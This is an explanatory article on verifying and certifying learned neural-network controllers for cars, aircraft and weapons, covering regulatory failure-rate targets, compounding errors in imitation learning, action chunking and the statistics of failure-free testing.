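# Verifying and certifying learned controllers for safety-critical systems and autonomous weapons

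## Learned controllers and the failure rates demanded of them

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into control actions for a machine such as a car, an aircraft, a robot or a weapon. Engineers choose the form of a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training procedure that sets those numbers from data or by trial and error. This works for tasks where nobody knows how to write good rules by hand, such as driving through city traffic from camera images.

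A learned controller is hard to vouch for. Certification authorities allow some machines no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and they want evidence that a machine meets this limit before it enters service. Control theorists, software engineers and regulators have not settled what evidence could show this for a trained network. The same question arises for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after a person activates them.

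### The closed loop

Suppose a car is following another on a motorway. Its radar measures the gap between them and how fast the gap is closing. A controller reads these measurements, say ten times a second, and computes a brake command, which an actuator (here the brake hydraulics) carries out. The car slows, the gap changes, and a tenth of a second later the radar measures the new gap. Engineers call the physical system under control, together with its equations of motion, the plant. Safety equipment in factories has the same chain of parts. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists them as detectors, a logic solver and actuating items, and includes anti-lock brakes and fly-by-wire flight controls among its examples.

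The state x consists of the gap and the speeds, the controller is a function π from states to actions, and the plant is a function f from a state and an action to the next state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the closed loop as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). For the two cars, each application of f covers 0.1 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 0.1 times the closing speed and the closing speed changes by 0.1 times the difference between the two cars' decelerations.

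In a control loop, each action changes what the controller receives next, so the effects of errors can add up. Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 30 metres, with both travelling at 25 metres per second. If they brake equally hard but the follower starts late, each tenth of a second of delay takes 2.5 metres off the final gap. A controller that makes a decision every tenth of a second can therefore brake one cycle late without harm, but a delay of twelve cycles uses up the whole gap. The per-decision error rate (the probability that one control decision is wrong in a way that matters for safety) is thus a different quantity from the failure rate (the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or mission).

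### Small networks and end-to-end controllers

A network that controls braking can be tiny. One that takes three inputs (gap, closing speed and own speed), passes them through two layers of sixteen units each, and outputs one brake command has 353 weights. Every input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can state what the network must do in terms of the inputs. For instance, it must brake fully whenever the gap is under 10 metres and closing at more than 10 metres per second.

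An end-to-end controller maps raw sensor data to actions in one trained model, without separately specified stages. A single colour image of 1280 by 960 pixels contains about 3.7 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write down which images show a braking car. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), a study of the obstacles to certifying machine learning for aircraft, describes version 12 of Tesla's self-driving software as a significant step toward end-to-end designs.

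A modular design is a middle option, in which one trained stage estimates the gap to the car ahead from images and a separate controller uses the estimate. Engineers can compare this estimate with a radar measurement. The problem with images remains, because even a flawless braking controller will hit the car ahead if the vision stage outputs 80 metres when the true gap is 20.

Developers train controllers in two main ways, and often combine them. In imitation learning, they record human drivers and adjust the network's weights until its brake commands come close to the drivers' commands in the same situations. In reinforcement learning, they let the network drive, usually in a simulator, and score each trip, with a large penalty for a collision and perhaps a small one for harsh braking. They then adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods typically improve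 average performance over the training situations, so a controller can be excellent in nearly all situations and still be badly wrong in a rare one.

### Why fixed code fails with a probability

If developers freeze the weights after training, as they usually do for a safety-critical machine, the controller is an ordinary deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Butler and Finelli acknowledge in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out, and that it is either correct or incorrect when measured against its specification (a precise statement of what it must and must not do). A program like this can still have a probability of failure because the world supplies a random sequence of inputs, and some of them trigger a wrong answer, so errors occur at random times.

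If a car's neural network brakes too weakly for pale trailers against a low sun, it will do so every time. How often this causes a crash depends on how often the car comes up behind a pale trailer in that light. The frequency of each kind of situation in real use is called the operational profile. The same network will have a different failure rate in a city with different light and different trucks, so a failure rate quoted without its operational profile is close to meaningless.

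When a chip fails from heat or age, the moment is unpredictable and a spare chip will probably still work. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. Rausand contrasts it with systematic failure, which follows deterministically from some cause and which people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like. Most mistakes of a trained network are systematic. They are design errors present in every copy, so a second computer running the same weights will make the same mistake, such as braking too weakly for a trailer.

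A network's performance can decline in service even though its weights stay fixed, because roads, vehicles or weather come to differ from the training data. Luettig and colleagues liken this decline to hardware failure because it is also a random process over time, but ageing is not its only cause.

### Target failure rates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that catastrophic failures in airliners be "extremely improbable". It began attaching numbers to such phrases in 1982. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. This limit applies separately to each failure condition that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

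For industrial equipment, the standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It sets failure targets per hour for functions in frequent or constant use, and per demand (each time the function has to act) for functions that may sit idle for years, such as an emergency shutdown. The testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces the target ranges for both.

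Road traffic has no comparable official target, so people usually compare automated cars with human drivers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the matching rate per mile.

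| Setting | Event | Rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner | Each catastrophic failure condition | about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | FAA |
| Airliner | Each hazardous failure condition (serious or fatal injury to a few people) | about 10⁻⁷ or less per flight hour | FAA |
| Industrial, SIL 4 | Dangerous failure of a safety function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | Intertek |
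| Industrial, SIL 3 | Same | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand | Intertek |
| Industrial, SIL 2 | Same | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand | Intertek |
| Industrial, SIL 1 | Same | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand | Intertek |
| US roads, 2025 | Deaths (observed) | 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| US roads, January to June 2026 | Deaths (observed) | 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles | Potter |

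The rows measure different things. The road figures count deaths, and one crash can kill several people, so the rate of fatal crashes is somewhat lower. They also cover all drivers, including drunk ones. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. That is about 300 times the airliner figure, but the airliner figure applies separately to each of an airliner's many catastrophic failure conditions.

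A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to accumulate a billion hours. This fits the FAA's description of the event as one that nobody should expect to happen in the whole operational life of all airplanes of the type. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it says that meeting the numerical guidelines provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

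In industry the same figure marks the edge of what a manufacturer may claim. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, sets 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest target for a single system in frequent or constant use. The drafters take that limit to represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. (Per decision the demand is far more severe, since a controller may make tens of thousands of decisions in an hour.)

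### Why checks made for code say little about weights

Suppose the specification for the following car says that it must never touch the car ahead, provided that the car ahead decelerates at no more than 8 metres per second squared. Verification checks whether the controller meets this specification. Validation checks whether both the controller and the specification are right for real use. A verified controller may still crash if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops much faster than any brakes could manage. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the evidence meets a required standard.

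For aircraft software, the evidence follows DO-178C, an industry standard whose methods suit code that people write. Developers break the system requirements down into high-level and then low-level requirements, write code for the low-level ones, and record which code and tests belong to each requirement. They test every requirement and, for more critical software, also measure structural coverage, the share of statements and branches that the tests have exercised. Code that no test has reached points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement or unintended behaviour.

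A hand-written braking rule such as "If the gap divided by the closing speed is under two seconds, brake fully" traces to one requirement, and two tests cover its two branches. The code for a driving network with 353 weights multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up, replaces negative results with zero and repeats. A single test will usually run every line and take both sides of the only branch. If the weights are scrambled so that the car accelerates into obstacles, the coverage measurement may well stay the same, because the code has not changed. The weights determine the behaviour, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not give the same coverage of behaviour.

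Tracing fails at a similar point. Developers can trace a system requirement to requirements on the data and on measured performance, and in Luettig and colleagues' account the data set then replaces the low-level requirements. A gap remains between these requirements and what the trained network does. For example, a model may be required to recognise some object with 98% probability. Tests can show that it reaches 98% on the test data, but someone still has to show that the other 2% does not endanger anyone and that the figure holds for data outside the test set. Luettig and colleagues describe predicting performance on such data as an active area of research. The older methods can still show that the program carries out the multiplications correctly and on time, but not that the result is good driving.

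### Four meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee for a controller can mean any of four things, and people arguing about whether learned controllers can have one often confuse the four.

A worst-case proof covers every case in a stated region. Li and colleagues frame the task as showing that some function F(x) is positive for every state x in a box. For the two cars, F could be the smallest gap over the next five seconds, and the box could hold all starting gaps from 40 to 100 metres and all closing speeds up to 15 metres per second. Their software computes a lower bound for F over the whole box. If the bound is too loose to decide, the software splits the box into smaller ones and tries again, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The method is sound, which means that it never returns "verified" for an unsafe system as long as its assumptions hold, and this guarantee involves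 no probabilities. The assumptions are demanding because the model f must describe the real car, including the effects of worn tyres and a wet road, and the radar must give the true gap.

A proved probability bound is a limit on the probability of failure, derived from other probabilities that are assumed to be known. For example, if each of two redundant brake computers fails within an hour with probability 10⁻⁵, and they fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the assumption behind estimates near 10⁻⁹, but two networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. One could also derive a crash probability from the distribution of road grip and of other drivers' braking, but nobody knows the far tail of that distribution well, and one-in-a-billion events lie there.

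Trials can give a statistical confidence bound without any knowledge of the controller's internals. Luettig and colleagues describe the European rules for landing systems in poor visibility, under which an applicant can show compliance with at least 46 successful approaches, at a confidence level of 90%. A system that succeeded only 95% of the time would complete 46 approaches without a failure about 9% of the time, so 46 successes out of 46 rule out, with 90% confidence, a success rate much below 95%. This holds only if the trial approaches resemble those in service, and a 5% failure rate is still far higher than one in a billion.

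Regulators today rely mostly on a disciplined development process for assurance of software. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the effects of a failure, the more rigorous the process has to be. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements treat the target failure rate as achieved. A figure such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for a system that contains software is therefore partly a calculation about hardware and partly a convention about process. The draft bases its requirements for avoiding systematic faults on industry's experience and judgement, and very little of that experience so far is with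 trained weights.

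## How small error rates accumulate over many decisions

A car controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so even a very low error rate per decision produces errors regularly. Whether an error leads to an accident depends on what happens after it.

### From decisions to hours

Suppose each decision is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. If np is also small, the probability is roughly np, the error rate times the number of decisions.

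Errors come 1/p decisions apart on average. At ten decisions a second, this gives the following figures.

| Error rate per decision | Average time between errors | Chance of at least one error in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 100 seconds | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 hours | 3.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 years | 0.0036% |
| 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.14 million years | 0.00000001% |

The last row comes from Butler and Finelli, who solve the formula for the error rate. If a system makes K decisions per unit of time and may fail with probability P in a mission of length t, the allowed error rate per decision is p = −ln(1 − P)/(Kt). They take a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. At ten decisions a second, the system makes 360,000 decisions, so the allowed error rate is about 10⁻⁹/360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

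This mission target is ten times stricter than the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision at 10 cycles a second. Real-time systems commonly run at 10 to 100 cycles a second, and at 100 cycles both per-decision limits are ten times smaller.

### Clusters and corrections

The calculation assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that every error counts as a failure. Butler and Finelli state the first assumption and add that a varying p would make reliability even harder to estimate. All three assumptions are wrong for a learned controller on a road, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

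When the network that brakes too weakly for pale trailers against a low sun makes one wrong decision, its next will probably be wrong too, because the camera image is nearly the same a tenth of a second later. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, as in the table's first row, but errors come in runs of 50, a run starts about every 83 minutes, compared with an error every 100 seconds if they came singly. Each run lasts five seconds, and braking twelve cycles late is enough to use up the following car's 30-metre gap. If errors were independent, twelve specified decisions in a row would all be wrong with probability 10⁻³⁶, but with runs of 50, the network makes twelve wrong decisions in a row every time the trailer appears.

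Many other errors do no harm because the next decision corrects them, which can greatly reduce the accident rate. In a simple model, the car is either normal, disturbed or crashed. When it is normal, each decision has a probability of 10⁻³ of being wrong, and a wrong decision makes the car disturbed. At each step while disturbed, the car returns to normal with probability 0.5, crashes with probability 10⁻⁴, and otherwise stays disturbed. A disturbance therefore ends in a crash with probability 10⁻⁴/(0.5 + 10⁻⁴), or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying by the error rate gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per decision, or one accident every 139 hours at ten decisions a second. If every error caused an accident, there would be one every 100 seconds.

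If the recovery probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, accidents become about fifty times as frequent, and one happens every 2.8 hours. Even with good recovery, the model needs an error rate near 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision to reach the FAA's target.

The model's weak point is that it treats recovery as a fixed number. The network that made the error also has to recover from it, but the disturbed condition may look unlike anything in its training data. For example, recordings of careful human driving almost never show the road as it looks from a car that has drifted half out of its lane.

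### LeCun's argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the accumulation formula famous in talks from 2023 on, as an argument against language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In his version, e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

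The usual reply is that a wrong token need not ruin the answer. A model can make a mistake in a calculation, check the result some lines later and correct it. The formula doesn't account for such corrections if e counts every wrong token, and it is nearly true by definition if e counts only errors from which the answer never recovers. In the second case, e can't be estimated from the rate of ordinary mistakes. Language models now write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and still reach correct answers. A model that answers correctly half the time after writing 20,000 tokens must have an unrecoverable error rate of at most about one in 29,000 tokens.

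In the recovery model above, the probability of surviving n decisions still falls exponentially, as about (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, so recovery changes the constant in LeCun's formula but not its form. Recovery is harder for a controller than for a language model in one respect, because a language model can revise a calculation before it gives its answer, while a car keeps moving and needs time and room to undo a bad steering command.

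### Drift away from the training data

Researchers in imitation learning have proved theorems about the same question. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the controller learns only from recordings of an expert, and developers measure its error rate in situations the expert encountered. Once the controller drives by itself, it can encounter situations the expert did not. The number of decisions in the task is called the horizon, H.

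Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a controller errs with probability p in the situations the expert encounters, and each decision adds at most 1 to the loss, its total loss over H decisions exceeds the expert's by at most H²p. At ten decisions per second, a one-minute drive has 600 decisions. If p is 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one mistake is about 6%. Suppose the first mistake puts the car in an unfamiliar situation and every decision after that is wrong. On average about 300 decisions remain, so the expected number of wrong decisions is about 18, compared with 0.06 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. Doubling the drive to two minutes quadruples the expected number to about 72.

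This bound is a worst case, but some problems do reach it, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They propose a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). The developers first train a controller on the expert's recordings. They then let the controller drive, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the action he or she would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the data, retrain on everything and repeat. The data thus come to include the controller's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

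The best controller that DAgger produces has an extra cost of at most about uHp. Here H is the horizon, p is the error rate that the best available controller achieves on the collected situations, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound is linear in H. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the trip, u may be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again, so DAgger's benefit depends on errors being recoverable.

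Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. A linear controller adjusted the steering five times a second, using an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Plain imitation did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. An earlier iterative method still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of training data, DAgger's controller never fell off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get unstuck.

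A racing game can put a kart back in the middle of the track after it falls off, but letting a half-trained controller make mistakes on a real road is dangerous. Someone has to be ready to take over, or the training has to happen in a simulator.

### When the horizon stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the weakness on long tasks that the quadratic bound had for years suggested in plain imitation came from how earlier theory measured error. The paper analyses training with the logarithmic loss, already standard for language models, which penalises a controller more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice.

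Their proof treats each trip as a whole. Until the imitator first departs from the expert, both have been in the same situations, so the chance of any departure during a trip is the same whether one follows the expert or the imitator. The imitator can do worse than the expert only on trips with a departure, so if the loss on a whole trip is at most R, the average extra loss is at most R times the chance of a departure. Training on m demonstrated trips reduces this chance in proportion to 1/m. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound is 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/m, which does not include the horizon. Here |Π| is the number of controllers that training could produce, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

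This is compatible with the accumulation formula. For a fixed number of demonstrations, longer trips contain more decisions to learn from, which lowers the bound on first mistakes per decision. LeCun's argument treats e as a constant independent of n, but under these conditions e depends on n.

The conditions are strict:

- The set of possible controllers must contain one that matches the expert exactly. Without this, the dependence on the horizon can return, and the best available controller's error gets multiplied by RH.
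- The same weights must serve at every step. If each step has its own, ln|Π| grows with the horizon.
- The total cost of a trip must stay bounded. If every step can cost 1, then R equals H and the growth is linear.
- If the expert acts partly at random, as human drivers do, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m.

Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same network architecture as its expert, so that the first condition held. For a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow significantly with the horizon. The gap did grow in a task where the model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

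The bound is also very far from safety targets. If the braking network's 353 weights are each stored as a 32-bit number and the network chooses from a fixed list of brake commands, |Π| is 2^11,296. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the network causes at most one more crash per thousand trips than its expert, the formula requires about 63 million demonstrated trips. Trained networks usually perform much better than such worst-case bounds guarantee, but the evidence for that performance has to come from another source.

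### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues count exact matches between imitator and expert. This makes sense for tokens or game buttons, but a steering angle is a real number, and a network that is off by a thousandth of a degree has not matched it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can approximate a smooth function ever more closely and still almost never output its exact value. An analysis of continuous control therefore has to track how small deviations develop.

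Suppose that a steering network's error pushes the car one centimetre to the same side at each decision, and that the car's existing deviation is multiplied by a factor a between decisions. With a = 0.95, the deviation levels off at 20 centimetres. With a = 1.05, it reaches 26 metres after 100 decisions, or ten seconds. Control engineers call the first case stable and the second unstable. The factor depends on both the car and the controller, so a new controller can make a stable system unstable.

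Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, H, even when conditions look favourable. In their construction, the controlled system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Yet for any learning method of a certain kind, there is a case in which the error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the achievable training error, until it reaches a cap. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 decisions and about 17,000 after 200. The number 1.05 is specific to their construction and is not an estimate for real cars.

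The proof uses two plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too few to show which plant the learner is facing. Doing nothing would be safe with both plants but would imitate the experts badly. A learner that imitates well therefore risks using the wrong expert's corrections, which would make its small errors grow.

The result covers learners that see only demonstrations, do not know the plant's equations, and produce a smooth, memoryless controller whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The result is worse if the plant itself may be unstable, because then no method that relies on expert demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth in error in every case. Some fighter aircraft are unstable without constant computer correction.

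A designer who knows the plant's equations can avoid compounding errors by considering only controllers that stabilise the plant. Imitation also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In a simulation of the hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found large compounding errors for plain behaviour cloning and smaller ones for a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. But sending the plant random commands, or none at all, eventually did better than any of the learned controllers.

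### Executing actions in chunks

In the same simulation, the diffusion policy improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time, even though it used less information. Robotics developers call this action chunking. The controller predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before it takes another.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, attribute the benefit of action chunking, in which the controller executes several actions before reacting again, to stability. If the plant is stable by itself, deviations die away while the controller is not reacting to them, whereas a flawed controller that reacts at every step can keep amplifying them. They prove that with long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant times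 the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the plant's stability constants. The guarantee does not cover a controller that predicts ten actions but executes only the first.

The condition often holds for robot arms, where the network outputs a target position and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. It fails for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where Zhang and colleagues found chunking "disastrous". For such systems, they instead propose adding random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out in some demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert gets back on course. If the system is smooth and the expert can stabilise it, the error grows at most linearly with the horizon. On HalfCheetah this worked about as well as DAgger,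 without letting an untrained controller control the machine.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the competing explanations. It compared chunking with a delayed controller, which computes a new action at every step from an observation several steps old, and with a version that picks the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates in simulated manipulation tasks, with the best chunk length or delay for each.

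| Task | One action per look | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero-90 (average of 90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A controller that acts on observations from a fixed number of steps earlier gets much of the benefit of executing actions in chunks, even though it still reacts at every step. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the robot had drifted less at the time of the older observation, so that observation is more like the training data. For smooth deterministic plants, they prove that error can grow like 2^H over H decisions when the controller acts on the current state. With chunks or delays of k steps, they prove an upper bound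 that grows like (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 decisions and k = 10, this reduces the growth factor from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still too large to be useful as a safety guarantee.

Another part of the benefit comes from the human habit of pausing, for example when grasping a drawer handle, because a controller given only the current image cannot determine how long the pause has lasted. The remaining advantage of chunks over a fixed delay seems to come from combining predictions based on observations of different ages. On a real robot arm making 15 decisions a second, with 50 trials per method on each of three tasks, random delays performed as well as chunking or better. At 50 to 60 decisions a second, delays alone were no longer enough.

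These are large gains, but a success rate of 94% still means about one failure in 17 attempts. Chunking also delays a car's reactions in traffic. Suppose a controller commits to ten actions at a time and carries out ten per second. If the car ahead brakes just after the controller takes a sensor reading, the controller reacts 0.9 seconds later than it would without chunking. That delay shortens a 30-metre gap by 22.5 metres.

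### Copies of one model

A manufacturer usually installs the same weights in every car, so the cars all make the same mistakes.

If a thousand cars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, and the failures are independent, the fleet averages one failure a day and has ten or more on about one day in nine million. If all the failures instead share one trigger, which occurs on one day in a thousand and affects every car, the average is still one failure a day, but a thousand happen on the same day. Both fleets have the same failure rate per mile, but they would place very different demands on emergency services.

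Real fleets will fall between these extremes. Most triggers are local, like one badly marked junction, and cars meet them at different times. But a power cut can darken a whole city's traffic lights at once, and a snowstorm or a faulty software update can reach thousands of cars within an hour. Human drivers make correlated mistakes too, as on the first icy morning of winter, but they differ in skill and caution, and some stay at home.

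Using different networks in different cars would help only to the extent that their errors differ. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption that separately programmed versions of software fail independently, because no experiment can confirm it at the very low failure rates that matter. This limits the value of voting among redundant computers, and the same limit applies to a swarm of weapons running one model. If all the cars run identical copies, engineers who find an error can correct it everywhere with one update, but any new error in the updated weights also reaches every car.

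## What failure-free testing can and cannot show

The most direct evidence of a controller's reliability is a record of how often it has failed. If the controller must almost never fail, that record will usually contain no failures, and we can use fairly simple statistics to work out how much it proves.

### The rule of three

If a controller fails in each trial independently with a small probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is about e^(−np). This is about 5% when np is 3, so a controller with a failure probability above 3/n would have less than about a 5% chance of doing so. After n trials without a failure, statisticians therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. They call this the rule of three.

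The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. For 90% confidence the number is 2.3, and for 99% it is 4.6. The 46 successful landing approaches in the European rules match the number for 90% confidence, since 2.3/46 is 5%. A single failure among the n trials raises the number for 95% confidence from 3 to about 4.7. Robotics experiments are usually small, so their bounds are loose. The real-robot tests of action chunking used 50 trials per method on each task, so even 50 successes would have supported only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability was below about 6%.

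The rule treats the controller as a black box, so it works as well for a neural network as for hand-written code. It assumes that testers sample situations as often as they occur in service, keep the weights fixed, and notice every failure. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If 10,000 trials come in batches of 50 nearly identical ones, they count as closer to 200 trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%.

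This kind of testing is practical for moderate reliability targets. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that figure. Tests after licensing supported it at high confidence. Showing with 99% confidence that software fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

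### Three billion hours

The FAA's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour requires about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of a thousand airliners would need about 1,000 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated test times for their stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. The table lists their results alongside the failure-free time that the rule of three requires for the FAA's figure.

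| Copies on test | Average time to first failure, 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission | Failure-free time for 95% confidence, 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli's test times are optimistic. A system that barely meets the target has a 37% chance of running for its average time to failure without failing, so running 10,000 copies for 114 years without a failure would give only 63% confidence that the system meets the target. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

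A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. A system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 5% chance of running for three billion hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of that failure rate has only a 74% chance.

Systems that seldom have to act take less time to test. If a system receives one input a month and a test of one input takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's average test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers gain nothing unless they can run the tests faster than real time, as in simulation.

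### Miles for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same kind of calculation for cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmarks were human drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
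| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A fleet that is safer than human drivers can still fail this test. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death.

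The second row allows for deaths during the test. The statistical error in a count of x events is about 1.96/√x of the count, so reducing the error to 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. The third row gives the 11 billion miles needed to detect a true 20% improvement in 80% of cases. Detecting a 5% improvement equally often would take 215 billion miles. If testers accept a 50% chance of missing a 20% improvement, 5 billion miles are enough. Over 11 billion miles, about 99 people would die in crashes if the vehicles were 20% safer, compared with about 124 at the human rate.

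Kalra and Paddock treat the human fatality rate as exactly known. They point out that it is actually an estimate that changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), and that accounting for this would require still more test miles. At the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 294 million.

They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That conclusion depends on fleet size. Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. Commercial driverless fleets have since made the smaller figures in the table attainable, but most of that evidence comes from driving among the public, after the release decision it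 was supposed to inform.

### Extrapolating from bug fixes

Developers rarely test one fixed program for long. They find a fault, fix it and test again, and the failure rate falls. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this trend and predict the failure rate of the latest version. Developers might therefore hope to extrapolate to 10⁻⁹ without the long test.

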